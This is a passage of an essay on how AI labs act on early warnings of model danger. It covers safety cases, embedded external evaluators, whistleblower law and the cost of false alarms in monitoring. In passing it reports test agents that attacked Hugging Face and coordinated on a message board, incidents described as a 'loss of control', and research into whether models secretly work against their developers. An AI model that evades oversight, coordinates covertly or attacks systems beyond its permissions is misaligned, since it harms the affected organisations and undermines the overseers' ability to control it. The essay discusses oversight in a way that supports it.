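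OpenAI disclosed in November that it has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This nearly eliminates one part of action lag, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

Leaders who use the models themselves will have a more current picture of what the models can do. They may learn much less about the danger, because they normally use a finished product that the company has trained to behave well, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests. An executive who wants to know how agents behave in tests should read some of the original records each month, including a few that the monitoring software didn't flag.

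### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. The people who want to go ahead have to make that argument. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch instead had to prove that it was unsafe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI said that it was using safety cases and that it required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release.

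Writing the argument down exposes its assumptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists numbered claims in its contents, including that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The veteran who judged a new coding tool by the failures of old ones reasoned in much the same way. But the report also lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A reader who thinks the new models are fundamentally different can see which claim to dispute.

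Safety cases have failed even in aviation, which has much more practice at writing them than AI labs do. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the design flaws involved. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

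### Outsiders with a desk

Outsiders can shorten interpretation lag if, like Intel's customers, they don't share the company's assumptions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

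METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company can redact only narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect.

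*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties matter for interpretation lag even if everyone is scrupulous, because people who share friends and an office building may also share a mental model. On staffing, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

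OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says each will study a particular question, such as whether models could secretly work against their developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, but thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that these narrower agreements fall short of that offer.

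Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This restricts the evidence most useful for detecting interpretation lag, because what employees believed on a given day may be recorded nowhere else.

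Both labs connect these arrangements with the White House accord they signed in September, which nobody can enforce in court. Illinois law provides for audits of AI developers that don't depend on the company's invitation, but an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own written policy would pass a company whose policy was out of date. A lawsuit can uncover more than such an audit. California is suing OpenAI over what its attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and a court could order the company to hand over messages staff wrote at the time.

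Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and independent testing. Under his plan, regulators could block a model if they judged its risk unacceptable, even if it was meant only for internal use. Regulators would therefore also need to interpret the evidence correctly.

### Protection for people who speak up

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. At OpenAI, only about 55 days passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and the discovery of the attack,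 so a quarterly report could easily have come too late.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A researcher who has found strange notes on a server would struggle to say that either is true. She has to interpret the evidence before she can be sure the law protects her for passing it on, and she may need other people's help to interpret it.

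In the EU, the general directive on whistleblowers now covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects a wider group than California's law, including contractors and former employees, and authorities must normally respond within three months. But it applies to reports of law-breaking, so someone who thinks a legal training run is dangerous may get little protection from it.

Neither law has been in force long enough to show whether it gets warnings to anyone sooner. The laws may help mostly by making people inside a company listen earlier, because they know an employee could take a warning outside it.

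### The case for reacting slowly

In May 1973, five months before the October war, Israel raised its readiness for an attack that Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, considered unlikely. The alert was expensive, and the attack didn't come. Zeira's correct prediction strengthened his reputation, so his colleagues had more reason to believe him in October, when he again considered war unlikely.

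Most alarms at an AI lab would probably be false. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 tests a month and agents go seriously out of bounds in five of them. Software that catches 90% of those five and wrongly flags 1% of the other tests will raise about 104 alarms, of which four or five are real. If each alarm stops a team for a day, the lab loses about 100 days of work a month to false alarms. At a 4% chance of danger, a precaution is still justified if the possible loss is more than about 25 times the loss from taking the precaution.

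The monitoring is expensive. OpenAI's new system adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Pauses can also put a lab behind its competitors. OpenAI said that its 11-day pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other labs were applying comparable standards. Leading American labs are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic's six-week delay was substantial.

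Faster updating also makes beliefs less stable. Suppose a quantity isn't changing and each measurement of it has a random error of typical size s. If a person closes a share k of the gap between her estimate and each new measurement, her estimate will wander around the true value by about s × √(k/(2 − k)). This is 0.38s when k = 0.25 and 0.77s when k = 0.75. For an executive who looks every quarter, the higher rate would cut the lag from nine months to one but double the random swings in her opinion. If she changes the company's plans with every swing, her staff will waste a lot of work.

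Testing every month and keeping k at 0.25 would cut the lag to three months without larger swings in her opinion, if the monthly tests are as accurate as the quarterly ones. If hurried tests have twice the error, her opinion will swing as much as it would with quarterly tests and k tripled to 0.75, and it will lag two months longer. Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2024 and chose better tests over more frequent ones.
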